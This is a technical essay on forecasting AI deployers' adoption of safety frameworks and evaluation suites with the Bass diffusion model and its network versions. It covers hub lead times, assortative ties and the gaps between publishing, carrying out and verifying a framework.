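# Forecasting when AI deployers will adopt safety practices: the Bass model and early adoption by well-connected firms

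## The Bass model and what counts as adopting a safety practice

The Bass model is an equation that forecasts how a new product or practice spreads through a population. It assumes that people and firms take up something new in response to outside pressure, such as advertising or a law, and to the example of others who already have. The American marketing scholar Frank Bass published it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), where he tested it on sales of eleven household goods and used it to forecast color television sales. He built on Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), which had described the same process in words. Mahajan, Muller and Bass (1995), in *Diffusion of New Products*, call the model an empirical generalization, meaning a pattern that has recurred across products, services and countries.

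Forecasters can apply the Bass model to AI safety to estimate when nearly all deployers will follow a safety practice that the largest AI firms already follow. A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system in its own products or operations, usually one based on another firm's AI model. A hospital that runs an AI assistant for its nurses is a deployer, and it probably did not build the assistant. A vendor supplies AI models, AI tools or cloud services. An integrator uses vendors' products to build or install systems for clients. Several companies may therefore stand between the firm that trained the AI model and the nurse who uses it, and each may or may not follow the practice.

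The practices are mostly safety frameworks and evaluation suites. A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a test finds one. An evaluation suite is a set of tests, packaged with software to run them, that measures an AI system's safety or dangerous abilities. Few firms train models large enough to need a framework, while almost any deployer could run an evaluation suite.

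There is unlikely to be a well-tested model for forecasting when AI deployers will adopt safety practices. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, found only a limited number of quantitative diffusion models for AI. The ones they list cover patents and the use of AI in companies and a university, but none covers a safety practice.

### The equation and one worked example

Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, counted in years. The Bass equation is

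dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

The left side is the speed of adoption, in shares of the population per year. On the right, 1 − F is the share that has not adopted yet, and p + qF is the yearly rate at which that share adopts. The constant p is outside influence, which affects non-adopters regardless of how many others have adopted. The constant q is imitation, which raises that rate more as F grows. Bertotti, Brunner and Modanese (2016), in *The Bass diffusion model on networks with correlations and inhomogeneous advertising*, give an example in which 70% have adopted after four years and q is 0.4. Imitation is then adding 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 8.4% of the population per year. With p at 0.03, outside influence would be adding another 0.9%.

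In the Bass model, every non-adopter is subject to both influences, innovation and imitation, and only the balance between them shifts over time. Writers on the model often speak of "innovators" and "imitators" as if they were two groups of people, but the equation doesn't divide people this way.

At the start F is zero, so all adoption comes from p. Then imitation takes hold and adoption speeds up, until the supply of non-adopters runs low and it slows again. The total traces a leaning S. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give its exact form:

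F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t))

The peak time, T, is when new adoptions per year are highest. The right side of the Bass equation expands to p + (q − p)F − qF², a parabola in F that peaks at F = (1 − p/q)/2. Substituting this value into the formula for F(t) and solving for t gives T = ln(q/p)/(p + q). The saturation time is when 90% of eventual adopters have adopted. Setting F(t) = 0.9 in the same formula gives a saturation time of ln[(1 + 0.9q/p)/0.1]/(p + q).

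With p = 0.03 and q = 0.4 per year, close to the averages that marketing researchers have found for consumer products, q/p is 13.3 and its logarithm is 2.59. Dividing by 0.43 puts the peak at about 6.0 years. (Bertotti and colleagues, who use the same values, put it at about 6.1.) By then 46% of eventual adopters have adopted, so more than half still lack the practice when new adoptions start to fall. Saturation comes at ln(130)/0.43, or about 11.3 years, more than five years after the peak.

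The peak always comes before half have adopted, because it lies at F = (1 − p/q)/2. When p is at least as large as q, there is no later peak, and adoption is fastest on the first day. In *The Bass Model*, a technical note to a marketing textbook, Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn give blockbuster films as the typical case. A strict law with a near deadline might have a similar effect on a safety practice.

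Nor does the date of the peak fix the date of saturation. The table shows what happens when either constant doubles.

| p | q | Peak (years) | Adopted at peak | 90% adopted (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 46% | 11.3 |
| 0.06 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 43% | 9.2 |
| 0.03 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 48% | 6.7 |

Doubling outside influence and doubling imitation bring the peak forward by almost the same amount, but doubling imitation brings saturation two and a half years sooner than doubling outside influence does. Late in the process, nearly everyone has adopters to copy, so how fast the remaining deployers adopt depends on the strength of imitation, and a little more publicity has hardly any effect.

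### Assumptions about the population

The plain model is simple because it makes some strong assumptions, most of which Lilien and colleagues list. One is that the population of eventual adopters stays the same size. But the number of AI deployers keeps growing, and most new deployers start without the practice. A forecaster can either track only the deployers that exist at a chosen date or add growth to the model. If the forecaster does neither, the number of adopters needed to reach 90% will keep changing in a way the forecast doesn't account for.

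A less obvious assumption is that everyone in the population eventually adopts. F is a share of eventual adopters, so F = 0.9 means 90% of those who will ever adopt. If only 60% of deployers ever will, F reaches 0.9 when 54% of deployers follow the practice, which is far from "nearly all". The 60% cannot be calculated from the equation, and past data may not help much in estimating it. Lilien and colleagues warn that most of the records behind published values of p and q come from innovations that succeeded, so forecasts based on them will look favorable for any new product. Color television is a risky comparison for a safety practice that costs money and brings in no revenue.

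The basic model also has no way for an adopter to quit. Langrené and colleagues describe an extension that subtracts a term for adopters who stop, in proportion to how many there are. Even a small rate of quitting can make a saturation forecast badly wrong. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, suppose that one adopter in twenty drops the practice each year and becomes a non-adopter again. Leaving random variation aside, adoption then levels off at about 88% and never reaches 90%.

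AI companies may abandon safety practices after adopting them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. A group that looks for violations will find more of them than a neutral survey would, but even a few per year would lower the Bass model's ceiling on adoption.

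### Published, carried out or verified

The Bass model treats adoption as a single yes-or-no event. This works well enough for a television set, which a household has either bought or not. Adoption of a safety framework is harder to define, because it could mean that a developer has published the framework, that the developer follows it, or that someone outside the company has checked that the developer follows it. These events happen at different times, and some firms will stop after publishing.

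California's law on large AI developers, SB 53, distinguishes between the first two. It applies to developers of the models that use the most compute, if they have over $500 million in annual revenue, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and tracks these documents.

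Publication is the easiest adoption event to assign a date to, but the number of adopters still depends on what counts as adoption. Twenty companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which began at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, as having published none. IBM and Samsung had published related documents, which METR lists separately. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which the developer must add protections. The number of adopters was therefore twenty, twelve or nine, depending on whether adoption means signing the commitments, publishing a framework, or publishing one with capability thresholds.

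Revisions also make the adoption date harder to determine. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the first from September 2023 and five from 2026. Dating adoption from version 1.0 assumes that all nine versions are the same practice, which may not be true.

With so few firms, the smooth S-curve is only a rough guide. Among twenty firms, a single adoption raises F by five percentage points. Langrené and colleagues describe a random version of the model, in which adopters arrive one at a time, that approaches the Bass curve only as the population grows large.

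Whether firms carry out their frameworks is much harder to see from outside. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria, which is a useful measure of what the companies have promised. The evidence about what they actually do comes from reviewers' judgment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) found a persistent gap between published frameworks and actual safety practices across the industry, but it did not count how many firms were following their frameworks at each date, which a diffusion curve requires.

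Verification has the shortest record. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines full verification as outside auditors checking a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. The closest example so far may be the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The pilot covered only the risk from misaligned AI agents that the companies use internally, over four weeks, so counting the four as verified adopters of their whole frameworks would be generous. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that leading developers' frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

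Fichman and Kemerer met the same difficulty in research on business software. *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation* (1999) compared the dates when firms acquired a technology with the dates when they deployed it, and called the distance between the two cumulative curves an assimilation gap. The gap was moderate for relational databases and a family of high-level programming languages, but very pronounced for CASE tools, which automate parts of software design. Many firms had bought CASE tools, but far fewer were using them. A diffusion model fitted to the purchases would have forecast near-universal use. Fichman and Kemerer add, in a passage quoted in Swanson's survey of such research, that a gap could be defined between any two events in the assimilation process. For AI safety practices, it could naturally be measured between publishing a framework and carrying it out.

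In the earlier example, if firms publish along the curve with p = 0.03 and q = 0.4 and each takes three years to do what it has published, 71% are carrying out the practice when 90% have published. The share carrying it out reaches 90% only after 14.3 years. If four in ten publishers never follow through, that share instead levels off at 60%. The publication data are identical in both cases, so a forecaster can't use them to tell which is happening. Fichman and Kemerer propose recording the date of deployment as well as the date of acquisition. For safety practices, that means finding out when a firm ran the tests, which takes much more work than noting when it published.

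### Ties, degree and hubs

The Bass equation also assumes that every non-adopter responds to F, the adoption share of the whole population, as if each firm had the same chance of meeting every other. This assumption matters most for the use of early adopters as a signal. Real organizations hear about a practice from particular suppliers, customers and partners. A small insurer may know what its software vendor does about AI testing but not what the insurer across town does.

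Network models include these connections. A tie is a link through which one member can influence another, and a member's degree, k, is the number of ties it has. A hub is a member with far more ties than most. In a scale-free network, the share of members with k ties is proportional to k to the power minus gamma, so a few hubs coexist with many members that have few ties. The larger gamma is, the faster the share falls as k increases. When gamma is 2, members with one tie are a hundred times as common as members with ten. In that case, if no member can have more than fifteen ties, about 63% of members have one tie and fewer than three in a thousand have fifteen.

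Bertotti and colleagues write a separate Bass equation for each degree in such a network, and in their solutions the hubs' adoptions peak first.

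## Why firms with many ties adopt first in the network model

A firm with many ties adopts early in the network model because it has more adopters to copy. Suppose a software company works with fifteen other firms and a small insurer works with only one. Once a fifth of partner firms run safety tests, the software company probably works with about three that do, while the insurer most likely works with none. The plain Bass model gives both companies the same yearly chance of adopting. Bertotti and colleagues changed the equation so that this chance grows with the number of ties.

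### One equation for each number of ties

The network model first groups the population by degree, or number of ties. All members with k ties form one class, and G_k is the share of that class that has adopted by time t. In one of the paper's examples, members with one tie make up 48% of the population. If half of them have adopted, G_1 is 0.5, and the class adds 24 percentage points to the adopted share of the whole population.

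The network model keeps p from the plain model's adoption rate, p + qF, but replaces F with A_k, the adopted share among the neighbours of a member with k ties. The model then multiplies this share by k, since every tie is another chance to be influenced. Finally, it divides the imitation constant q by m, the mean degree of the network. The result is

dG_k/dt = (1 − G_k)(p + k(q/m)A_k)

Each degree has its own equation, so a network whose best-connected firm has fifteen ties needs fifteen equations. They must be solved together because firms with one degree have neighbours with other degrees. Nobody has adopted at the start, so every G_k begins at zero.

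Dividing by m lets us compare networks with different numbers of ties, because a member with the average number of ties always has imitation strength q. Otherwise, a network with twice as many ties would have twice as much imitation, and adoption would be faster just because of that. If all members have the same number of ties, k/m is 1 and the model reduces to the plain Bass equation. How quickly a firm adopts therefore depends on how many ties it has relative to the average.

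The equations still need a value for A_k, which depends on which firms have ties with each other. The simplest assumption is random mixing, where a firm's degree has no effect on its neighbours' degrees. (Network researchers call such a network uncorrelated.) Real ties are rarely this random, and other patterns change the results, but random mixing gives a simple formula.

Even under random mixing, a neighbour is not a typical member of the population. A member with ten ties is ten times as likely to be at the other end of a given tie as a member with one. If P(h) is the share of members with h ties, the adopted share among neighbours is

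A = [P(1)G_1 + 2P(2)G_2 + 3P(3)G_3 + …]/m

In a scale-free network with gamma = 2 and at most fifteen ties per member, the average member has 2.1 ties, but the average neighbour has 4.5. Since well-connected members adopt earlier, the share of adopters is higher among a firm's neighbours than in the population. This is partly why adoption is faster on such a network than in the plain model.

### How adoption rises with the number of ties

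Random mixing makes A the same for every class, which allows a solution in one line. Dividing both sides of the equation by 1 − G_k turns the left side into the speed at which −ln(1 − G_k) grows. The right side becomes p + k(q/m)A. Adding up both sides from the start to time t gives

−ln(1 − G_k) = pt + kS(t)

Here S(t) is the accumulated pressure per tie, which equals q/m times the running total of A over time. Solving for the adopted share gives

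G_k = 1 − e^(−pt − kS(t))

The formula implies that, among firms with the same number of ties, the share that has not adopted is e^(−pt) multiplied by e^(−S) once for every tie. These firms have so far resisted both the outside influence and the influence through each tie. For a firm with fifteen ties, e^(−S) is multiplied in fifteen times, so it is less likely to remain a non-adopter than a firm with fewer ties.

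With p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, solving the equations numerically for the network above gives an S of about 0.037 after 2.5 years. The chance that a given tie has not yet led to adoption is then e^(−0.037), or 96.4%, and the chance that outside influence has not is e^(−0.075), or 92.8%. Multiplying the two gives 89%, the share of one-tie members who have not adopted, so 11% have. For members with fifteen ties, 96.4% multiplied by itself fifteen times is about 57%, and outside influence reduces this to 53%, so 47% have adopted. Across the whole population, 14% have adopted.

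| Ties (k) | Share of population | Adopted after 2.5 years | −ln(1 − G_k) − pt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3% | 10.6% | 0.037 |
| 2 | 15.8% | 13.8% | 0.074 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 22.9% | 0.184 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 35.8% | 0.369 |
| 15 | 0.3% | 46.7% | 0.553 |

The last column is proportional to k, and a forecaster can test this prediction with adoption records from a single date, sorted by number of ties. Plotting −ln(1 − G_k) against k should give a straight line with slope S and intercept pt. The forecaster can check whether the line is straight without knowing p, q or gamma. If it curves, the model is wrong for that population, possibly because firms respond to the share of their partners that have adopted rather than the number.

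S is positive as soon as anyone has adopted, so under the formula members with more ties are ahead at every later date. In *Dynamical patterns of epidemic outbreaks in complex heterogeneous networks*, Barthélemy, Barrat and colleagues had derived the same exponential dependence on k for infections. An epidemic can start among people with few contacts, so people with many contacts may be behind at first, but under the paper's equations they always overtake the others. In simulations on networks of 10,000 members, the average number of ties among the newly infected fell over time, and the members with the fewest ties were typically the last to be infected.

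But most early adopters are not hubs. In the example, members with fifteen ties are so rare that they make up about 1% of all adopters after 2.5 years, while members with one tie make up almost half. Bertotti and Modanese (2018), in *The Bass diffusion model on finite Barabasi-Albert networks*, found a similar pattern on networks that grow as newcomers attach to well-connected members. Members with one tie always made up the largest share of new adopters, although their adoptions peaked later than those of any other group. So a list of the first firms to adopt a safety practice is a poor guide to which firms are hubs. A forecaster has to identify the hubs by counting ties, then look up when those firms adopted.

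### What the mean-field shortcut leaves out

These equations are a mean-field model, which treats all members with the same degree as alike and ignores who has a tie with whom. The proportionality to k doesn't depend on this shortcut. Miller, Slim and Volz (2011), in *Edge-Based Compartmental Modeling for Infectious Disease Spread Part I*, studied infections on large random networks in which people keep the same contacts throughout. They define θ as the probability that a given contact has not yet passed on the infection. A person with k contacts is then still uninfected with probability θ^k, which has the same form as before, with θ in place of e^(−S). Their model has no outside influence, and adding it would again multiply this probability by e^(−pt).

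Their equations closely matched simulated epidemics on four networks of 500,000 members with very different degree distributions. The straight-line test is therefore sound for any large network with random ties, even if the mean-field equations give the wrong value of S.

Dates are less reliable because they depend on S itself. Di Lucchio and Modanese (2024), in *Diffusion on assortative networks*, point out that a member with few ties adopts much earlier next to a hub than at the end of a long chain. The mean-field model gives members in both positions the same adoption curve.

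The model also includes hubs that a real network may not have. It assigns a small share of the population to every degree up to the maximum, even when that share is less than one member. Whether a real network has a member with a hundred ties can change the date of the peak for everyone. *The Bass diffusion model* (Di Lucchio and Modanese, 2024) builds networks of 1,000 members with gamma = 2.5 and solves an equation for each member. With random mixing, total adoption peaked at time 7.7 when the largest hub had 46 ties, at 6.2 when it had 92, and at 6.3 when it had 140.

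Simulations that followed each member's decisions on the same networks put the peaks at 8, 7 and 10 time steps. These are only examples, and the two methods' results differ most for the network with the largest hub. Still, the peaks differed by a fifth or more even though the networks had the same gamma and number of members. Relying on gamma alone would be unwise for a population of a few dozen AI firms, where one company may have far more partners than any other.

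### How early the hubs peak

The table gives peak times that Bertotti and colleagues computed for random mixing, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.4. The figures for networks with up to 100 ties per member come from *Innovation diffusion equations on correlated scale-free networks* (Bertotti, Brunner and Modanese, 2016). The last column gives the hub lead as a ratio, so a lower percentage means an earlier warning.

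| Highest degree | Gamma | Hub class | Hubs peak (years) | Total peaks (years) | Hub peak as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 15 ties | 3.5 | 4.4 | 80% |
| 15 | 2 | 15 ties | 2.5 | 4.1 | 61% |
| 15 | 2.5 | 15 ties | 2.4 | 4.5 | 53% |
| 15 | 3 | 15 ties | 2.3 | 5.0 | 46% |
| 100 | 2 | 50 ties | 1.4 | 2.4 | 58% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 50 ties | 1.3 | 3.5 | 37% |
| 100 | 3 | 50 ties | 1.3 | 4.7 | 28% |

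New adoptions among hubs peak early because hubs run out of non-adopters early. In the example with gamma = 2 and up to fifteen ties, non-adopters with fifteen ties are adopting at a rate of 0.62 per year after 2.5 years, compared with 0.07 for those with one tie. By then about half of the hubs have adopted, but few one-tie members have. The hubs' rate keeps rising, but the fall in the number of hubs left to adopt soon outweighs it, so new adoptions among them decline.

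The hub lead grows with gamma, mostly because the rest of the population adopts more slowly. When members can have up to fifteen ties, raising gamma from 2 to 3 makes the hubs' peak come 0.2 years earlier and the total peak 0.9 years later. At gamma = 2, members with fifteen ties hold about 2% of all tie ends, so their early adoption has some effect on others. At gamma = 3, they hold less than 0.3%, and 83% of the population has a single tie. As gamma rises further, nearly everyone has one tie, and the total peak approaches that of the plain Bass model, at about six years. A long hub lead is therefore not evidence that hubs are speeding up adoption by others, since the lead is longest when hubs affect others least.

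Dividing by mean degree also contributes to the longer lead. A member with fifteen ties has 7.1 times the average number when gamma is 2, but 11.4 times the average when gamma is 3, because the average is lower. Each tie therefore has more influence in the model when gamma is 3. If real ties have the same influence in both networks, the gap between the two cases will differ from the one in the table.

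In the networks where members have up to 100 ties, the 50-tie class represents hubs. Bertotti and colleagues did not use the 100-tie class because it is such a small fraction of the population that observing it would have no statistical value. A scale-free network of 10,000 members is expected to have 0.6 members with exactly 100 ties when gamma is 2, and 0.008 when gamma is 3.

The 50-tie class is only a little better, with an expected 2.4 members when gamma is 2 and 0.07 when gamma is 3. A forecaster would have to group all members above some number of ties. About 63 of the 10,000 members would have at least 50 ties when gamma is 2, but only about one would when gamma is 3. So the gamma 3 network, which has the longest lead in the table, has almost no hubs to watch. A group whose members have different numbers of ties will also peak at a somewhat different time from the 50-tie class.

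The original paper's abstract gives a wider range for networks with up to 100 ties, with hubs peaking at 10% to 60% of the total peak time. The figures near 10% come from networks in which hubs are tied mostly to other hubs. Under random mixing, the published ratios for these larger networks run from 28% to 58%.

### Watching hubs to forecast the total

Bertotti and colleagues propose using the hub lead to forecast adoption. Someone who watches the best-connected members early on could predict when total adoption will peak, even without knowing q for that innovation. If q is known from similar cases, the same equations can be used to predict when adoption will peak in each class.

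The forecaster must first know gamma and the highest degree. Gamma can be estimated from a sample, without mapping the whole network. Bertotti and colleagues suggest asking people who adopted a similar product earlier how many others they showed it to. The answers give an estimate of how many members of the network have each number of ties. Asking for names as well would show whether hubs mostly have ties with other hubs. For AI safety, the forecaster could ask a sample of deployers how many firms they told about the last testing practice they adopted.

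The highest degree is harder to estimate from a sample, because a small sample will probably miss the largest hub. Di Lucchio and Modanese give a rule of thumb that, in large scale-free networks, the number of members grows roughly as the highest degree to the power gamma − 1. At gamma = 3, the largest hub in a network of 10,000 members should have about 100 ties. This is only an average, and their results show how much the actual largest hub can matter.

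An error in gamma can shift the forecast by more than a year. Suppose that adoption among members with fifteen ties peaks after 2.5 years. If gamma is 2, total adoption should peak after 4.1 years. If gamma is 3 and the ratio of q to p is the same, total adoption should peak after 5.4 years (2.5 × 5.0/2.3).

The date when adoption by hubs peaks also can't determine both p (outside influence) and q (imitation), because raising either one makes the peak earlier. Bertotti and colleagues suggest fitting the equations to the hubs' whole adoption curve instead, but they write that a detailed statistical method, including the treatment of uncertainty in the estimates, "must be developed". That method would have to work with very small samples. If a forecaster can observe twenty hubs and the model expects 47% of them to have adopted, chance alone gives that share a standard error of 11 percentage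 points. The forecaster also can't recognize a peak until adoptions have fallen for some time, which shortens the advance warning the hubs provide.

Research on epidemics offers a way to avoid having to find the hubs. Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, monitored the friends of randomly chosen people. This works because a person's neighbours in a network have more ties than average, as in the example, where the average member has 2.1 ties and the average neighbour 4.5. They followed 744 Harvard students, divided between a random group and a friend group, during the 2009 flu outbreak. By day 16 the friend group had a statistically significant lead, 46 days before daily cases peaked in the whole population. The method didn't require mapping the network or estimating gamma, but it gave only an early warning, and predicting the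 date of the peak would still require a model.

*Disease Surveillance on Complex Social Networks* (Herrera, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) used simulations to compare monitoring the best-connected people with monitoring acquaintances of randomly chosen people. In a scale-free network of 10,000 people, the 100 with the most contacts reached 1% infected 27 days before the population did when each early case infected three others on average. When each infected five others, the lead was about 15 days. The epidemic is faster in the second case, so the ratio of the two dates may have changed less than the number of days between them. But a forecaster who doesn't know how contagious the disease is can't tell which lead to expect, and an unknown q causes the same difficulty for the Bass model. Herrera and colleagues concluded that finding the best-connected people is often impractical and that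 monitoring acquaintances is more robust, although it gives less warning.

Hubs have a clear lead only when some members of a network have far more contacts than others. In a network of students who nearly all had a similar number of contacts, the best-connected group led by only 2.5 days in the slower epidemic, and the acquaintances were infected no earlier than a random sample.

It also requires imitation. Garcia-Herranz, Moro and colleagues (2014), in *Using Friends as Sensors to Detect Global-Scale Contagious Outbreaks*, tested the friend method on Twitter, using accounts that randomly chosen users followed. For the 32 most widespread hashtags, these accounts were on average 7.1 days ahead of the random users. Among 24 hashtags that first appeared during the study, the lead ranged from 20 days to a few hours or none.

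The followed accounts led partly because they posted almost three times as often, which gave them more chances to use any hashtag early even without imitation. When the researchers shuffled the times of the posts to measure this effect, the real lead fell outside the shuffled range for about 65% of the hashtags. A similar problem is likely with AI companies. A firm with many partners is often also a large firm, so it might adopt early because it has a bigger budget and more staff to run safety tests.

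Garcia-Herranz and colleagues also note that a message broadcast to everyone should reach central and peripheral users at the same time. The network Bass equations give the same result when q is zero, because S then stays at zero and adoption in every class follows 1 − e^(−pt), whatever its degree. If most deployers adopt a safety practice because a law applies to all of them equally, the hubs will adopt hardly any earlier than the rest, and watching them will give almost no warning of wider adoption.

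## What happens when ties are not random or outside pressure is uneven

The hub leads calculated so far depend on the assumptions that firms form ties at random and that outside influence is equally strong for all of them. Neither assumption is likely to hold among AI companies. Large firms may work mostly with other large firms, or one vendor may serve hundreds of small customers, and some laws apply only to large developers. Bertotti and colleagues changed both assumptions, solved the equations again, and found that some of the changes lengthen the hub lead while others nearly remove it.

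### Who has ties with whom

In the network equation, A_k is the adopted share among the neighbours of a member with k ties. Without random mixing, calculating it requires P(h|k), the probability that a tie of a member with k ties leads to a member with h ties. Then

A_k = P(1|k)G_1 + P(2|k)G_2 + P(3|k)G_3 + …

Under random mixing, P(h|k) is hP(h)/m for every k. In other networks it can take many values, but every tie has two ends, so the ties from one class to another must match the ties coming back:

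kP(h|k)P(k) = hP(k|h)P(h)

The scarcity of hubs limits how many small firms can be tied to one. When gamma is 2, members with one tie are 225 times as common as members with fifteen. Even if the fifteen-tie hubs had ties only with one-tie members, just one in fifteen of those members would be tied to a hub.

A network is assortative when hubs have ties mostly with other hubs, and disassortative when hubs have ties mostly with members that have few. The assortativity coefficient r measures this from −1 to 1, with random mixing at 0. In the simplest assortative formula that Di Lucchio and Modanese describe, a share r of each member's ties goes to members with the same number of ties, and the rest are random. With gamma at 2 and at most fifteen ties per member, 2% of a top hub's ties go to other top hubs under random mixing. Setting r to 0.3 raises that to 31%.

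The formula for adoption by degree still works, except that the accumulated pressure per tie, S, now differs between classes:

G_k = 1 − e^(−pt − kS_k(t))

The straight-line test from the previous section therefore fails, but the shape of the curve gives some information about the network. The plot of −ln(1 − G_k) against k bends upward in an assortative network, because hubs have early adopters for neighbours. It flattens in a disassortative network, but it also flattens if firms respond to the share of their partners that have adopted, so a forecaster who sees a flattening line can't tell which of the two is the cause.

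### Hubs that work mostly with other hubs

The model has an exact solution in the extreme case where every firm has ties only with firms of its own degree. Firms with k ties are then a separate population that follows the plain Bass equation, with kq/m in place of q, and their adoptions peak at ln(kq/(mp))/(p + kq/m). With p = 0.03, q = 0.4, gamma = 2 and up to 100 ties per firm, the mean degree m is 3.17. Adoptions peak after 0.84 years among firms with 50 ties, which have an imitation constant of 6.3, and after 9.2 years among firms with one tie, which have a constant of 0.13. The hubs therefore lead by more than eight years, but firms of other degrees don't learn from them.

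The assortative networks that Bertotti and colleagues studied are less extreme, since their classes still mix. Even so, adoption among members with 50 ties peaks at about the same time as in the extreme case.

| Gamma | 50-tie members peak (years) | Total peaks (years) | Hub peak as share of total | Same share under random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 2.5 | 32% | 58% |
| 2.5 | 0.51 | 4.8 | 11% | 37% |
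| 3 | 0.49 | 5.4 | 9% | 28% |

(A caption in the paper puts the first share at about 20%, but the figures in its table give 32%.)

A warning of almost five years, as at gamma = 3, would be very useful, but it probably depends on a network that can't exist. As the previous section showed, a network of 10,000 members with gamma = 3 has only about one member with 50 ties or more, so that member has no similarly connected members to form ties with. *Comparison of Simulations with a Mean-Field Approach vs. Synthetic Correlated Networks* (2021), by Bertotti and Modanese, shows the same problem in networks they built tie by tie. Even when they aimed for assortative ties, the average degree of a member's neighbours stopped rising for the best-connected members, because there were too few other hubs for them to connect to.

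Assortative ties also move the total peak earlier or later, depending on the network. With at most fifteen ties per member, the peak comes earlier than under random mixing, at 3.2 years instead of 4.1 when gamma is 2. With up to 100 ties and gamma = 3, it comes later, at 5.4 years instead of 4.7. This is probably because well-connected members adopt in an early burst while one-tie members lag behind. The total peak falls during that burst when well-connected members are numerous, but it falls later when gamma is 3 because more than 80% of members have only one tie.

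### Hubs with many small partners

Disassortative ties slow adoption a little. With gamma = 1 and at most fifteen ties, Bertotti and colleagues put the total peak at 5.2 years, compared with 4.4 under random mixing. Their method of constructing P(h|k) didn't work for disassortative networks with other values of gamma. Bertotti and Modanese later used a different method at gamma = 3, with up to 99 ties, and again found a slight delay. Di Lucchio and Modanese report that the peak comes about 4% later with that method than under random mixing.

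These results cover only total adoption, but a simple case suggests what happens to the hubs' lead. Suppose each vendor has fifteen customers and each customer is tied only to its vendor. Di Lucchio and Modanese describe earlier work which found that scale-free networks with one-tie members break up into such stars when researchers make them as disassortative as possible. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, the equations put the vendors' peak at about 2.8 years and the total peak at about 3.8, a ratio of 74%. The vendors adopt first because any of their fifteen customers can influence them, and the customers then copy the vendors. The lead is shorter than in the assortative networks above, but here the hubs' adoption causes much of the later adoption.

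Adoption is fastest when a network combines both patterns. In Barabási-Albert networks, where newcomers attach to well-connected members, members with few ties tend to have better-connected partners, while hubs have a slight tendency to connect to other hubs. In the mean-field equations with gamma = 3, the overall adoption rate peaks at 88% of the random-mixing time if each newcomer makes one tie, 93% if it makes two and 96% if it makes three. Bertotti and Modanese suggest that adoption starts easily among the connected hubs and then spreads quickly to their less-connected partners. The advantage disappears when newcomers make four ties, and with five, adoption is slower than under random mixing.

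The coefficient r would not reveal this pattern, because it is about −0.10 for the fastest of these networks and −0.08 for the slightly slow disassortative one. A forecaster can see how hubs affect everyone else by looking separately at the neighbours of small and large members.

### Networks built one tie at a time

All the peak times above come from mean-field equations. Di Lucchio and Modanese also built assortative versions of the 1,000-member random networks from the previous section. They repeatedly picked two ties and swapped their ends, favouring swaps that brought the network closer to an assortative pattern. Each member keeps the same number of ties, so any change in the peak comes from who is connected to whom.

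The table compares the two kinds of network. Gamma is 2.5, every member has at least two ties, p is 0.025 and q is 0.155. One pair of columns comes from solving an equation for each member, and the other from simulating each member's decisions.

| Largest hub (ties) | r of assortative network | Peak, assortative (equations) | Peak, random (equations) | Peak, assortative (simulated) | Peak, random (simulated) |
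|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.55 | 6.16 | 7.72 | 6 | 8 |
| 92 | 0.17 | 4.84 | 6.2 | 6 | 7 |
| 140 | 0.11 | 4.6 | 6.32 | 5 | 10 |

Assortative ties bring the peak forward in every row of the table. The abstract of the paper by Di Lucchio and Modanese states the opposite, but the paper's table and main text both show an earlier peak. *Generation of scale-free assortative networks via Newman rewiring for simulation of diffusion* (Di Lucchio and Modanese, 2023), an earlier paper, supports this result. It reports a peak at 2.0 in an assortative network whose largest hub had 132 ties, and at 3.1 in a random network whose largest hub had 126.

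This conflicts with the results for large mean-field networks, where assortative ties delayed the peak. Di Lucchio and Modanese attribute the conflict to the mean-field method, which allows fractional hubs and assigns the same adoption curve to all members with the same number of ties.

Averaging across firms can misplace the peak of adoption, as a population of pairs shows. If every firm has exactly one tie, the mean-field equations reduce to the plain Bass model, which peaks at 6.0 years when p = 0.03 and q = 0.4. But such a population consists of separate pairs, and *Diffusion of new products with heterogeneous consumers* (Fibich and Golan, 2021) gives the exact solution for two members. With the same constants, that solution peaks after 3.6 years, at less than half the height. A firm in a pair has only one partner to copy, and until one of them adopts, both depend on outside influence.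 Solving a separate equation for each firm doesn't fix this error, because those equations also use the partner's average chance of having adopted. Simulations avoid the error, so it is reassuring that they also put the assortative peak earlier.

But the method is probably not the whole explanation, because the networks differed too. The mean-field networks had many members with a single tie, and one of the slow assortative ones had an r of 0.86, far above anything in the table. Di Lucchio and Modanese found that networks with one-tie members break up into isolated pairs and triples when exchanging ties makes them assortative, so they required every member to have at least two. The mean-field equations also gave an earlier peak when nobody had more than fifteen ties. When Bertotti and Modanese compared the two methods on similar small networks, with at most nine ties per member, the peak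 times agreed qualitatively.

Gleeson, Melnik and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy of mean-field theory for dynamics on real-world networks*, compared mean-field predictions with simulations on 21 real networks. They found that accuracy depended on the average number of ties and the average number of ties that neighbours had. A forecaster studying a few dozen AI firms whose partners are known has little reason to rely on the mean-field approximation, since simulating each firm is easy.

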